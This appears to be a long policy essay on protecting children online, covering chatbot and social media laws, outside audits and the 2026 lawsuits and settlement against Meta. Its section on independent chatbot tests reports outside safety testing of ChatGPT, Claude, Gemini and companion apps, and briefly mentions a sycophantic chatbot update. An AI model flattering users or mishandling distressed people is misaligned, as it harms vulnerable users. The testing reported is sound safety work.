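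Eight in ten British children now use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). The laws above were mostly written for social media, and some chatbots fall outside them. The legal scholar Lorna Woods, whose analysis Posos Devrani summarises, points out that the Online Safety Act may not cover a standalone chatbot that is neither a search engine nor a place where users share content with one another. The Act would probably cover a site where people publish AI characters for others to talk to, but it might not cover a teenager's private conversation with a company's own model, where nobody else can see what goes wrong.

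The Design Code has not caught up with AI either. The EU's separate AI Act does not presume that a system is high-risk merely because children are likely to use it. Chatbot companies have added safeguards for children anyway. Wood's second study could not establish why, but suggests that American lawsuits over children's suicides and new state laws may have contributed.

The British government plans to close part of the gap. Its proposals, which also include a ban on social media for under-16s, would require chatbots to keep under-18s away from features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction". That wording could miss a general chatbot that drifts into sexual role play, as Meta's did with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. It would also not cover a chatbot that encourages a delusion or mishandles a conversation about suicide.

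### American laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires companies to have a way of detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

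California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, after bereaved parents had sued chatbot companies. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, and leaves out those used only for customer service. A company may not offer such a chatbot without a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also

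- say that the user is talking to an AI;
- remind the user at least every three hours, by default, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images and suggestions that the minor engage in sexual conduct.

People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York leaves enforcement to the attorney general, whose office has many other responsibilities.

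Requiring reminders by default improves on Instagram's Take a Break, which hardly any teenagers turned on. But many troubling conversations will end before the three-hour reminder appears. California's extra protections for minors also depend on whether the company knows a user is a minor. A company that never checks ages will know of few minors, so under a strict reading it would benefit from not checking, much as companies can benefit in lawsuits from not studying their products. Requiring companies to estimate users' ages would remove that advantage, but it would also reduce everyone's privacy somewhat.

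From July 2027, companies must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. This will give outsiders information that only the companies have now. The number will be hard to interpret because it could rise if a chatbot gets better at detecting distress, if more people use it, or if it is worsening users' distress. The law requires a company to have a protocol and count its referrals, but sets no standard for how often the chatbot must respond well.

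Other states have taken up similar measures. Because users can easily move between states and maintaining 50 versions of a chatbot would be difficult, the strictest workable rule may end up applying to most Americans. Instagram's response to the Design Code may have had a similar effect for teenagers outside Britain.

### The ban on nudification apps

Legislators can be reactive too. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI apps that undress people in photographs without their consent, and AI systems for making child sexual abuse material. Undressing apps had existed since at least 2019, but the ban came only after the scandal over Grok's images. X had restricted Grok in January, nearly 11 months before the ban applied.

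For Grok, the law mainly makes it harder for X to reverse a safeguard it announced under pressure. The law can have a larger effect on future products, because the next company to build an image generator will know before launch that this feature is illegal, and its lawyers will have a reason to ask for tests. A rule that reacts to one company's failure can therefore make later companies proactive, if they would otherwise have made the same mistake.

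The EU added the ban through an amendment to its AI Act that also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Those duties are supposed to make companies look for dangers before release. The amendment therefore sped up the response to a well-known harm while delaying rules that might reveal new ones. Companies had argued that they needed more time and clearer technical standards, a reasonable request for a complicated law, and legislators were under no pressure from a scandal to keep the earlier date.

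### Privacy, speech and small companies

People may have to show their face or an identity document to a pornography site or its contractor to prove that they are adults. A leak of those records could do serious damage. Companies can reduce the danger by keeping only the result of each check. Under the Design Code, a service can also avoid having to find out who is a child by giving every user a child's level of privacy protection. This would work for many settings on a social network, but not for pornography.

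Wrong age estimates also burden adults. Many services had no process for appealing against one, and only six of the 32 that Ofcom analysed could report how many appeals had succeeded. Without those figures, neither the companies nor Ofcom can tell how many adults the checks wrongly exclude.

The free speech objection is stronger against bans than against safer defaults. In a survey of 29,169 European children aged 9 to 16, reported in LSE's *Social media bans risk excluding children from important opportunities* (2026), 45% said that age restrictions on social media would not make them feel any safer, and 45% agreed that a ban would limit their freedom and rights. Children have a stake in rules that restrict them, so their views are not neutral, but some do find friends or help online that they lack at home. Making accounts private by default keeps strangers out while still letting children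 use the service, so it restricts speech much less than the ban that Britain plans for 2027.

Small companies find these laws hardest to follow. Ofcom judged the direct cost of age checks affordable, but many pornography sites lost visitors and advertising revenue when they introduced the checks. By April 2026, about 90% of the busiest sites had age checks, compared with a quarter or fewer of the least visited. A small site that complies may therefore be at a disadvantage to competitors that don't, which supports more consistent enforcement as much as lighter rules.

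Exempting small companies would leave out companion apps that need safety testing. The Digital Services Act reserves its heaviest duties for services with at least 45 million users in the EU, a threshold that Character.AI would miss even if all of its 25 million reported users lived there. Nomi and Chub AI, the companion apps that had no dedicated safety staff, are smaller still. For chatbots, it would be better to base duties on what the product does, since an app that offers a lonely teenager a romantic partner needs testing before launch even if it has few customers.

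## When outside audits work

When companies assess their own risks, outside auditors are supposed to check that they do it honestly. Facebook has had such auditors since 2012, and other large platforms in Europe have had them since 2024, but the auditors have improved paperwork more than products. A few audits and tests have done better, and an experiment with factories in India helps explain why.

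### Five ways an audit can fail

Suppose an outside auditor had visited the invented chatbot company in March, a month after its tester wrote the memo about crash diets.

| Part of the audit | How it could fail the users |
|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The company hires a firm that never gives its clients bad news |
| What the auditor may see | The auditor reads the safety policy, but not the memo or any conversations |
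| Which standard applies | The company passes if it has a safety policy, however many dangerous replies the chatbot gives |
| Who reads the result | The report goes only to managers who already know about the diets |
| What follows a failure | The company writes a polite reply and changes nothing |

Any one of these failures could leave the chatbot recommending crash diets. If each of the five parts worked four times in five, independently of the others, a dangerous fault would lead to a fix only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If the auditor had a one-in-ten chance of seeing the right records, that would drop to 4%, and it couldn't exceed 10% however good the other parts were.

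One flaw in an audit's design can also undermine the rest of it. An auditor who wants next year's contract may never ask for a damaging memo, and the company can then truthfully say it handed over everything the auditor requested.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The FTC's order required an outside professional to assess the company's privacy programme every two years for 20 years, and Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC.

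Around 2014, a personality quiz app collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Most had never installed the app, but Facebook let apps collect data about their users' friends. The data reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and Facebook learned of this from a newspaper in December 2015. PwC nevertheless concluded, in its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017, that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to protect users' information. The scandal broke in March 2018.

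The quiz app had obtained the data through a feature that worked as Facebook designed it. An assessor who checks only whether controls operate as the company describes can easily pass such a feature. An assessor could have seen the danger by building a simple app and looking at what Facebook supplied to it.

In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and tightened the assessments. Assessors now had to test samples and gather their own facts instead of relying mainly on what Facebook's managers told them. The FTC also gained the power to remove an assessor.

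### The civil rights audit

Facebook agreed to another audit in 2018, though no law required it, after civil rights groups and members of Congress pressed the company about discrimination. Laura Murphy, a former head of the American Civil Liberties Union's legislative office, led the audit with lawyers from a civil rights firm. They published three reports over two years.

During the audit, Facebook banned praise of white nationalism and widened its rules against misleading people about how to vote. It also stopped advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from choosing their audience by age, sex or postcode. Facebook agreed to that last change in a settlement of several lawsuits, so the audit was at most part of the reason for it.

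In their final report in July 2020, the auditors condemned Facebook's decision to leave up posts in which President Trump made false claims about postal voting. They could embarrass the company but not overrule it. Sheryl Sandberg said Facebook would not make every change the auditors wanted, though it created a senior civil rights position.

Facebook had chosen and paid these auditors, yet they criticised it harshly in public. Murphy's reputation depended more on civil rights groups than on future corporate clients, which may explain her frankness. It also helped that the auditors published as they went along, while Facebook still had time to respond.

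### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, each company chooses and pays the auditor for its yearly audit. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Many of the auditors already had relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press.

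The auditor judges the company on each duty separately. The table uses KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers KPMG's own audits and those of its competitors.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall verdict | 84% | 83% |
| Verdicts on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
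| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Most companies pass on most duties but fail overall because a single negative verdict is enough to fail them. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) objects that this gives an inaccurate view of how well a service complies. Google has a point, since all five of its services failed despite passing on 94% of their duties. Because five in six services fail, the overall verdict also doesn't help parents tell which ones are dangerous.

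Verdicts on single duties can also mislead. In 2025 Wikipedia had the highest share of negative verdicts, while X, according to KPMG, received only positive ones, some with comments, on the duties its auditor judged. This is partly because Wikipedia's auditor judged whole articles of the law at once and KPMG applied each verdict to every duty in the article, but X had also changed its auditor.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in 2024 to give negative verdicts on how a company assessed and reduced its risks. It found, for example, that X had not properly examined how its recommendation system affected those risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, saying that the European Commission was still investigating and might reach a different view. X then hired BDO, which followed industry guidance and gave no verdict on duties that the Commission was investigating.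 Albert asks whether companies have already captured the audits if they can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one.

EY had taken the same approach with Facebook in 2024, leaving out 14 provisions, including the protection of minors. The auditors reason that the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no legal basis for these omissions and notes that FTI reached conclusions about X while it was under investigation. An auditor could also give a provisional verdict and say what evidence might change it. Because auditors leave these duties out, their reports are least informative about the companies of greatest concern to regulators.

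Facebook and Instagram received no overall verdict in 2025 because so many investigations were open. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the European Commission found that their addictive design, including infinite scrolling and autoplay, broke the law. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* reports a preliminary finding that they failed to protect users from scam advertisements. Auditors might have raised either problem earlier.

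Even where auditors gave a verdict, the standard was often the company's own. The Act requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Facebook defines "frequently" as seven violations in a year and responds with a 24-hour block. EY could check whether Facebook followed this rule, but its contract excluded legal interpretation, so it did not say whether seven was too many. In its YouTube audit, EY also declined to give an opinion on the design or operation of the algorithms, which determine what most people watch.

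### What the audits changed

Google's report gives the clearest list of changes that followed an audit. EY made 21 negative findings in 2025, and Google says it had already fixed 18 of them. Several concerned terms and conditions. One set of Google Maps terms had been available in only three of the EU's 24 official languages for almost 11 months, and one YouTube policy was missing in 16. EY also suggested making it easier for some users to report illegal content, including in the Play Store. These fixes are worthwhile because they help people understand the rules and report content, but they would not have prevented most of the harms in the earlier cases.

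Some platforms have stopped showing advertisements to minors altogether, which KPMG attributes to the Act's ban on profiling them. The audits may have encouraged this, but the ban would have given companies a reason to do it anyway.

The audits could help most by checking the risk assessments that the Act requires before some launches. In the first round, at least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry one out. Albert notes that they did not say that any particular feature should have had an assessment. The Commission was more direct with TikTok, opening a case after the company launched an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok then withdrew the rewards from the EU.

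The 2026 reports show that even a clear audit failure can lead to little change. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, and the company again refused to check ages across its site. Pornhub argues that checks would endanger adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites, but FTI rejected this argument. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, also report that X discussed sexualised AI images mostly as something people make elsewhere and bring to its platform, even though the scandal over Grok's pictures happened that same year. An auditor who checked only whether X had a section on AI images would have found no problem.

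### Testing the product

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) studied how the first auditors of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok examined algorithms, and found that their methods were inconsistent and lacked technical depth. The auditors used techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and watching staff carry out a procedure. These work well for accounts because a control that works today will probably work tomorrow, but a recommendation system changes constantly and treats each user differently.

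Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research that shows how documents can mislead an auditor. TikTok tells users why it recommended a video, but it gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor could confirm that TikTok provides explanations without noticing that many are false.

One proposal is to simulate users instead. To find out whether a platform targets advertisements at minors, for instance, an auditor could create several teenage accounts, give them different interests and see whether their advertisements differ. The result doesn't depend on the company's paperwork, though the company might recognise the accounts and treat them differently.

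Arturo Béjar and Cybersecurity for Democracy used a similar method in their 2025 test of Instagram's Teen Accounts. Between March and July, they used test accounts to try 47 of 53 listed safety features, doing what a teenager or a predatory adult might do. They judged 30 of the features (64%) ineffective or no longer available, while nine worked with limitations and eight worked fully. After Babel reports that Instagram still encouraged teenagers to follow adults they didn't know, and that those adults could then message the teenagers who followed them.

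Meta objected that the testers had misrepresented how its tools work and how families use them. It also cited its own findings that the accounts help teenagers, including that they spend less time on Instagram at night.

The 64% figure is a weak measure of how safe Instagram is. A break reminder counts as much as a block on messages from strangers, and a feature counts as a failure if Meta removed it, even if a better one replaced it. The testers were also critics of Meta, and Béjar has testified against the company. But the tests of individual features are strong evidence because anyone with a phone can repeat them. The testers' opinion of Meta doesn't affect whether an adult stranger can message a teenage account after Meta has said this is impossible.

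A test like this can show that a protection fails, but it uses too few accounts to show how often that happens to real teenagers. Meta could find out by comparing similar teenagers with and without the protection, as it often does to measure engagement. The best audit would combine an outsider's choice of tests with access to the company's data. Béjar's team had complete freedom to test and publish, but it saw only what users see, and nobody had to act on its findings.

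### Who should pay the auditor

The strongest evidence on payment comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial involving 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, stayed in the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

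- the regulator assigned each auditor to a plant at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the plant;
- other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report that a plant met a standard when it did not.

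The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, enough to move a typical plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The improvement was modest, but it came from changing the auditors' incentives while the pollution limits stayed the same.

The trial can't show how much of this was due to the central fund, because the researchers made the changes together. Random checks might achieve a lot even if companies kept paying their auditors. Social media and AI are also harder to audit than factory chimneys. A technician can remeasure a chimney's emissions and compare the result with a numerical legal limit, but no law limits how many unwanted messages a teenager may receive. Gujarat's regulator could also close plants that broke the rules, so they had reason to fear accurate reports.

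Random assignment would be harder in Europe, where a few big firms audit about two dozen services and may have other business with them. A central fund looks easier, since the Commission already charges the largest platforms a yearly fee for supervising them. The Commission could also collect the audit fees and choose the auditors, in which case X could not have replaced FTI after a bad report.

### The auditor in Meta's settlement

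Meta's August 2026 settlement with US states restricts how teenagers can use its apps and gives an independent auditor more access than most outsiders have had. Under the terms quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta and a bipartisan committee of at most six state attorneys general's offices must agree on the auditor. The auditor has access to staff, systems, raw data, and internal documents and communications, and can take concerns directly to the committee.

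If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta has to produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. New Mexico had failed to get comparable terms in its own case against Meta that month, according to *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026).

Because both sides must approve the auditor, Meta can't just hire a lenient firm, though it can reject a strict one. With access to internal communications, the auditor could find warnings like the ones about private accounts, which became public only through lawsuits. But the auditor may not get to see documents that Meta's lawyers mark as privileged. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that, at the hearing where she approved the deal, the judge raised concerns about Meta's handling of privilege.

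The auditor mainly checks whether Meta does what it agreed to do. For age checks, this includes whether Meta can distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set level of accuracy within a year. But Meta could comply fully with other measures while teenagers continued to receive sexual messages. Béjar wants the company to be required to prove that harm has fallen, using independent measurements of what young people experience.

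The states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that parents therefore won't be able to judge for themselves whether the apps are safe enough. Some secrecy is reasonable, since detailed descriptions of weaknesses could help predators exploit them. The states could protect those details and still publish a few figures, such as the measure of unwanted sexual advances that Béjar has proposed. Without published figures, parents and reporters can't press for changes that the attorneys general neglect.

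### Independent tests of chatbots

Outside audits of consumer chatbots are only beginning. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so it must be audited under Article 37. The first services the Commission designated, in April 2023, published their audits about 19 months later. On that timetable, ChatGPT's would appear around March 2028. Because it would be an audit of a search engine, it might pay little attention to conversations that don't involve searching. Illinois will also require audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, but those audits will cover other risks.

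Most independent testing comes from researchers and campaign groups who use chatbots as the public does. In April 2025, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford tested Character.AI, Nomi and Replika and advised that no one under 18 use AI companions. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors seven months later, but it was also facing lawsuits, so it is hard to tell how much the tests contributed.

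Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research institute RAND (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. The chatbots avoided direct answers to the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous, but were inconsistent on those of intermediate risk. Repeating each question was useful because a chatbot can answer safely once and dangerously the next time. However, questions asked in isolation can't reveal problems that develop over a long conversation.

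The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test of ChatGPT in August 2025, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5. In October it gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 120 prompts about subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, and judged 43% of GPT-4o's answers harmful and 53% of GPT-5's. With so few prompts, the difference could be due to chance. OpenAI objected, fairly, that the group had tested the version for software developers, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards. But OpenAI's own tests that month also found serious weaknesses in how the August version of GPT-5 handled people in distress.

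No chatbot company seems to have announced that an outside test of this kind made it delay a release. A company might have delayed one without saying so, but these testers can rarely cause a delay because they usually get a new model on the same day as everyone else. Government institutes have tested some models before release, mainly for dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks.

OpenAI could give outsiders a similar opportunity through the "alpha" phase it promised after the sycophantic update. It could let independent clinicians and child safety researchers test a new version for two weeks, choose their own prompts and publish the results whether or not OpenAI agreed with them. OpenAI would still decide when to launch, but it would do so knowing that the public would soon see the testers' findings.

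## Lawsuits over social media design

A court can make a company pay for the harm it caused, which is a stronger threat than embarrassment by an outside tester. Managers who expect to pay have a reason to act before anyone is hurt. For more than two decades, American law largely protected social media companies from having to pay. Lawyers found a way around that protection in 2021, and five years later their lawsuits cost Meta more than any regulator ever had.

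### How damages enter a launch decision

In the earlier example of a $10 million safeguard, a $500 million harm had a 10% chance of happening. Suppose a court would make the company pay the full $500 million if the victims won. The company's expected damages are then $50 million multiplied by the victims' chance of winning. If that chance is one in 50, the company expects to pay $1 million and saves money by leaving the safeguard out. If the chance is above one in five, the safeguard costs less than the expected damages.

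The threat of liability can deter a company even if nobody sues, as long as its lawyers believe that somebody could sue and win. Courts can also offset the effect of victims never suing by awarding more than the loss. If only one harm in ten led to a payment, awards of ten times the loss would restore the company's incentive to prevent harm. Punitive damages, which juries add to punish bad conduct, partly serve this purpose, though juries seldom calculate them this way.

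*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, uses four points of comparison to set out when the threat of lawsuits should work better than rules made in advance.

Liability leaves the choice of safeguard to the company, which is an advantage if the company understands the danger better than a regulator does. Meta is a good example, since its staff had estimated how many unwanted interactions private accounts would prevent, and outsiders saw the figure only years later.

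Lawsuits also deter a company less when it can't pay for the harm it causes. A start-up with $20 million can't lose more than that, so it has little more reason to prevent a $500 million harm than a $20 million one. Shavell thought regulation was better in such cases. This is a much bigger problem with a new app run by a few people than with Meta.

Regulation also has an advantage over lawsuits when companies are likely to avoid being sued because the harm is spread thinly across many people, takes years to appear or has several possible causes. Harm from social media is hard to sue over for such reasons. An eating disorder can develop over years, and a girl's family may never learn what an app showed her.

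Finally, relying on lawsuits can cost less than regulation, because regulators have to inspect safe companies as well as dangerous ones, while courts act only after someone complains of harm. But a trial about a single user's mental health can last more than a month, so this advantage shrinks when thousands of people sue.

Shavell concluded that rules and liability often work best together, with rules setting a minimum and liability giving companies a reason to deal with dangers the rules leave out. He warned that companies protected from lawsuits for following the rules would do no more than the rules required. Critics of the safe harbour in Britain's Online Safety Act now make much the same argument.

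### Why the threat was weak

In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A service that moderated nothing would have faced less legal risk. Congress responded a year later with Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post.

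Congress wanted companies to moderate content without fear of lawsuits, but the courts soon extended the protection to companies that ignored warnings. An anonymous AOL user posted advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number as the one to call. Zeran, who had nothing to do with them, received death threats and asked AOL for help, but more advertisements appeared. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court ruled that he could not sue AOL over the advertisements, even though the company knew about them.

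The court's reasoning was sensible up to a point. If a complaint were enough to make a company liable, the company would delete almost anything people complained about. But the ruling also meant that a company that had received an accurate warning was as safe from this kind of lawsuit as one that had never heard of the problem. In the example above, the victims' chance of winning fell close to zero, so the safeguard no longer saved the company more than it cost.

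Complaints about design did no better at first. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend impersonated him on the dating app Grindr and sent more than 1,000 men to his home and workplace. Herrick argued that the app was defective because it lacked features to stop impersonators. A federal appeals court rejected his claim in 2019 because the harm came from profiles another user had written.

### How design claims got past Section 230

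Snapchat used to offer a filter that printed the user's speed on a photo or video. In 2017 three young men in Wisconsin died when their car hit a tree after reaching 123 miles per hour. One of them had opened the filter shortly before the crash. Parents of two of the men sued Snap, alleging that the company knew many users believed the app would reward them for recording a speed above 100 miles per hour.

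In May 2021 a federal appeals court let *Lemmon v. Snap* proceed. The court treated Snap as a manufacturer, with the same duty as any other to design its product with reasonable care. The parents did not object to anything a user had posted, and their sons would have died even if the picture had never left the phone. The court did not decide whether Snap had been careless.

Snap removed the filter the following month, saying that few people still used it. A man injured in a crash in Georgia had sued over the same filter in 2016, so the safeguard lag was at least five years. Snap had previously added a warning against using the filter while driving. It had known about the crashes throughout, but in the spring of 2021 it became more likely to have to pay for one. The filter's unpopularity would have made it easy to give up, though, so the case doesn't show that Snap would have removed a feature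 it needed.

Lawyers for families and school districts then applied the same argument to the main features of social media. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, considered each alleged defect separately, asking whether a company could fix it without changing how it publishes users' posts. She let the plaintiffs pursue claims over weak parental controls, missing age checks and appearance-altering filters, which passed this test. She ruled that Section 230 protected endless feeds and the failure to set default time limits or block use at night.

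Her distinction is hard to apply to something like an endless feed, which engineers designed but people scroll through for its content. States had another way around the problem, because Section 230 doesn't protect a company's own statements. A state can use its consumer protection law to sue a company that calls its app safe when internal research suggests otherwise.

### The verdicts of 2026

| Case | Main claims | Result | What happened next |
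|---|---|---|---|
| A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Negligent design | $6 million verdict, 25 March | Judge refused to overturn it in June; Meta appealed in July |
| New Mexico against Meta | Misleading the public about child safety; public nuisance | $375 million verdict, 24 March; $567 million order, August | Meta is challenging both |
| States against Meta, Oakland | Addictive design, deception, collecting data from children under 13 | Settlement of up to $17.1 billion, 26 August | Judge approved it the same day |
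| Two teenagers against four companies, Los Angeles | Addictive design | Settlements by 2 November | No verdict |

Kaley, the plaintiff in the first Los Angeles case, was 20 at the time of the trial. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million in social* (2026) reports that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, two years below Instagram's minimum age. She testified that she used to run to the bathroom at school to check how many likes her posts had. Her lawyers blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters for her depression and her distress about her appearance.

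Meta and Google replied that her medical records described abuse at home, and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. The jury only had to find that her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her difficulties, not that the apps had caused all of them. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70%.

Kaley's case was a bellwether trial, one of a few early trials that indicate how a large group of similar cases might go. The verdict shows companies that a jury may hold them responsible even when a plaintiff has other troubles, as most plaintiffs will. It can't settle what social media does to teenagers in general, because nobody knows how Kaley would have fared without social media.

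Meta's share was $4.2 million, about what it earned in 11 minutes in 2025. About 2,000 related lawsuits were pending at the time. Meta would surely win some, but Kaley's case had shown that it could lose, and losing all of them on the same terms would cost it $8.4 billion.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict against Meta and Google, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta then appealed, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social* (2026). If Meta wins the appeal, the threat of design claims could weaken again.

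A second Los Angeles trial would have helped show whether the first jury was unusual. Two teenagers said that addictive design had caused their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Meta settled with both in October. Snap, the last defendant left, settled on 2 November (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026)), while the lawyers were still choosing the jury (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

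New Mexico's case relied on what Meta had told the public. According to Gioino's *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections New Mexico already* (2026), a Santa Fe jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law, with a penalty that comes to $5,000 each. In August a judge ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the whole community, which he compared to air pollution. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, for a total of $942 million.

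In April, Meta threatened to withdraw its apps from New Mexico rather than comply with the court's demands, a threat it could hardly make to most of the country.

### What Meta agreed to in August

The Oakland trial began on 18 August with claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, and the parties had expected it to last through October. Meta settled after eight days, before Zuckerberg was due to testify. Ortutay and Chan report in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial over teen* (2026) that Meta had estimated in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought that sum unlikely or even impossible, but a 1% chance of it would be an expected loss of $14 billion, more than the roughly $12 billion Meta guaranteed to the states.

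The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Gonzalez Rogers entered it as a consent judgment, so a court can enforce it. Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion with similar limits for teenagers, according to ComplexDiscovery, bringing Meta's potential total to about $18 billion. New Mexico and Florida stayed out, and Florida says it will pursue Meta on its own, Orlando Weekly reports.

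The most important terms for users under 18 depend partly on what other companies do:

| Term | If Meta acts alone | If its rivals accept similar duties |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook together | One hour on each app |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of the limit and the block | Five years | Ten years |
| Payment to the states, without Texas | About $12 billion | About $17 billion |

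Only a parent can lift the daily limit, and time spent on direct messages or on videos of 22 minutes or longer doesn't count towards it. Meta will also hide like counts by default, mute most notifications during school hours, prompt teenagers after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Teenagers will also have the option to choose a non-personalised feed and turn off autoplay. Most of the terms last ten years, and an independent auditor will check compliance for the first five.

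Default protections for teenagers work only if Meta can identify teenagers. Within a year, it has to apply some form of age assurance to every user in the participating states. If it has not assessed a new user's age after 14 days, it will give them a teenager's account, whatever age they gave.

The agreement also limits how often the checks may mistake a minor for an adult. After two years, Meta's own methods may make this mistake for at most 5% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds, not counting those who deliberately cheat. Out of a million users aged 13 to 15, up to 50,000 could therefore miss the protections without Meta breaking the agreement.

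Meta also has to set up an independent foundation for research on social media and give it data from users who consent. The foundation's research could reduce the advantage a company gains by not studying its own products, since outsiders might find the harm anyway. Rossini asks in *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026) how the foundation will stay independent of Meta. Relying on consent could skew the results if the teenagers who are worst off are less likely to share their data.

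The judge approved the settlement at once and gave Meta six months to make the product changes, according to PPC Land (2026). Some may not appear until late February 2027, so it is too early to know whether they help.

### Why the terms depend on TikTok and YouTube

Meta (2026) argues that restrictions on one company will achieve little, because teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another". Meta has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is probably right about some teenagers. If Meta alone cuts them off after two hours, it loses usage, and they may spend a third hour on TikTok instead.

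The settlement addresses the earlier problem of two competitors who each skip a safeguard for fear of losing business to the other. Meta must adopt the milder limits whatever its rivals do, but the stricter ones begin only when those rivals are under similar duties. If they never are, the time limit and the night block can lapse after five years.

The second stage is less strict than it sounds, because a teenager who splits two hours a day equally between Instagram and Facebook would lose no time. A teenager who spends both hours on Instagram would be cut to one.

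According to Bansal and Hendrix, rivals can meet the condition by making a similar settlement, becoming subject to equivalent laws, or complying voluntarily in a way that others can verify. Meta names TikTok and YouTube, while the terms that Bansal and Hendrix describe also include Snap. The condition can also fail if a new competitor has at least five million teenage users who each spend at least 30 minutes a day on it for four months. Without that clause, Meta and its old rivals might be bound to strict limits while teenagers moved to an app that had none.

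The condition does more to protect Meta than to persuade TikTok or YouTube to accept similar terms. To release the rest of Meta's money, those companies would have to restrict teenagers' use and make large payments themselves. A company that refuses can keep its teenage users, perhaps gain some of Meta's, and pay nothing unless someone sues it.

Pressure from the states could change this, since they stand to gain about $5 billion from Meta by bringing the other companies under equivalent limits. They can do so by suing TikTok and YouTube or by passing laws. But they can't easily offer a rival a lighter deal, because a state that settles comparable claims on more favourable terms has to adjust Meta's terms too.

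AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, lists "regulatory capture via litigation" among the criticisms of the deal, meaning that Meta has used a lawsuit to shape rules for its competitors. That is probably true, though a daily limit could still be good for teenagers. The risk is that the rules for other companies will include whatever exceptions Meta negotiated for itself. Regulators would normally consult the whole industry before writing a rule for it.

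### Did the threat change what companies built?

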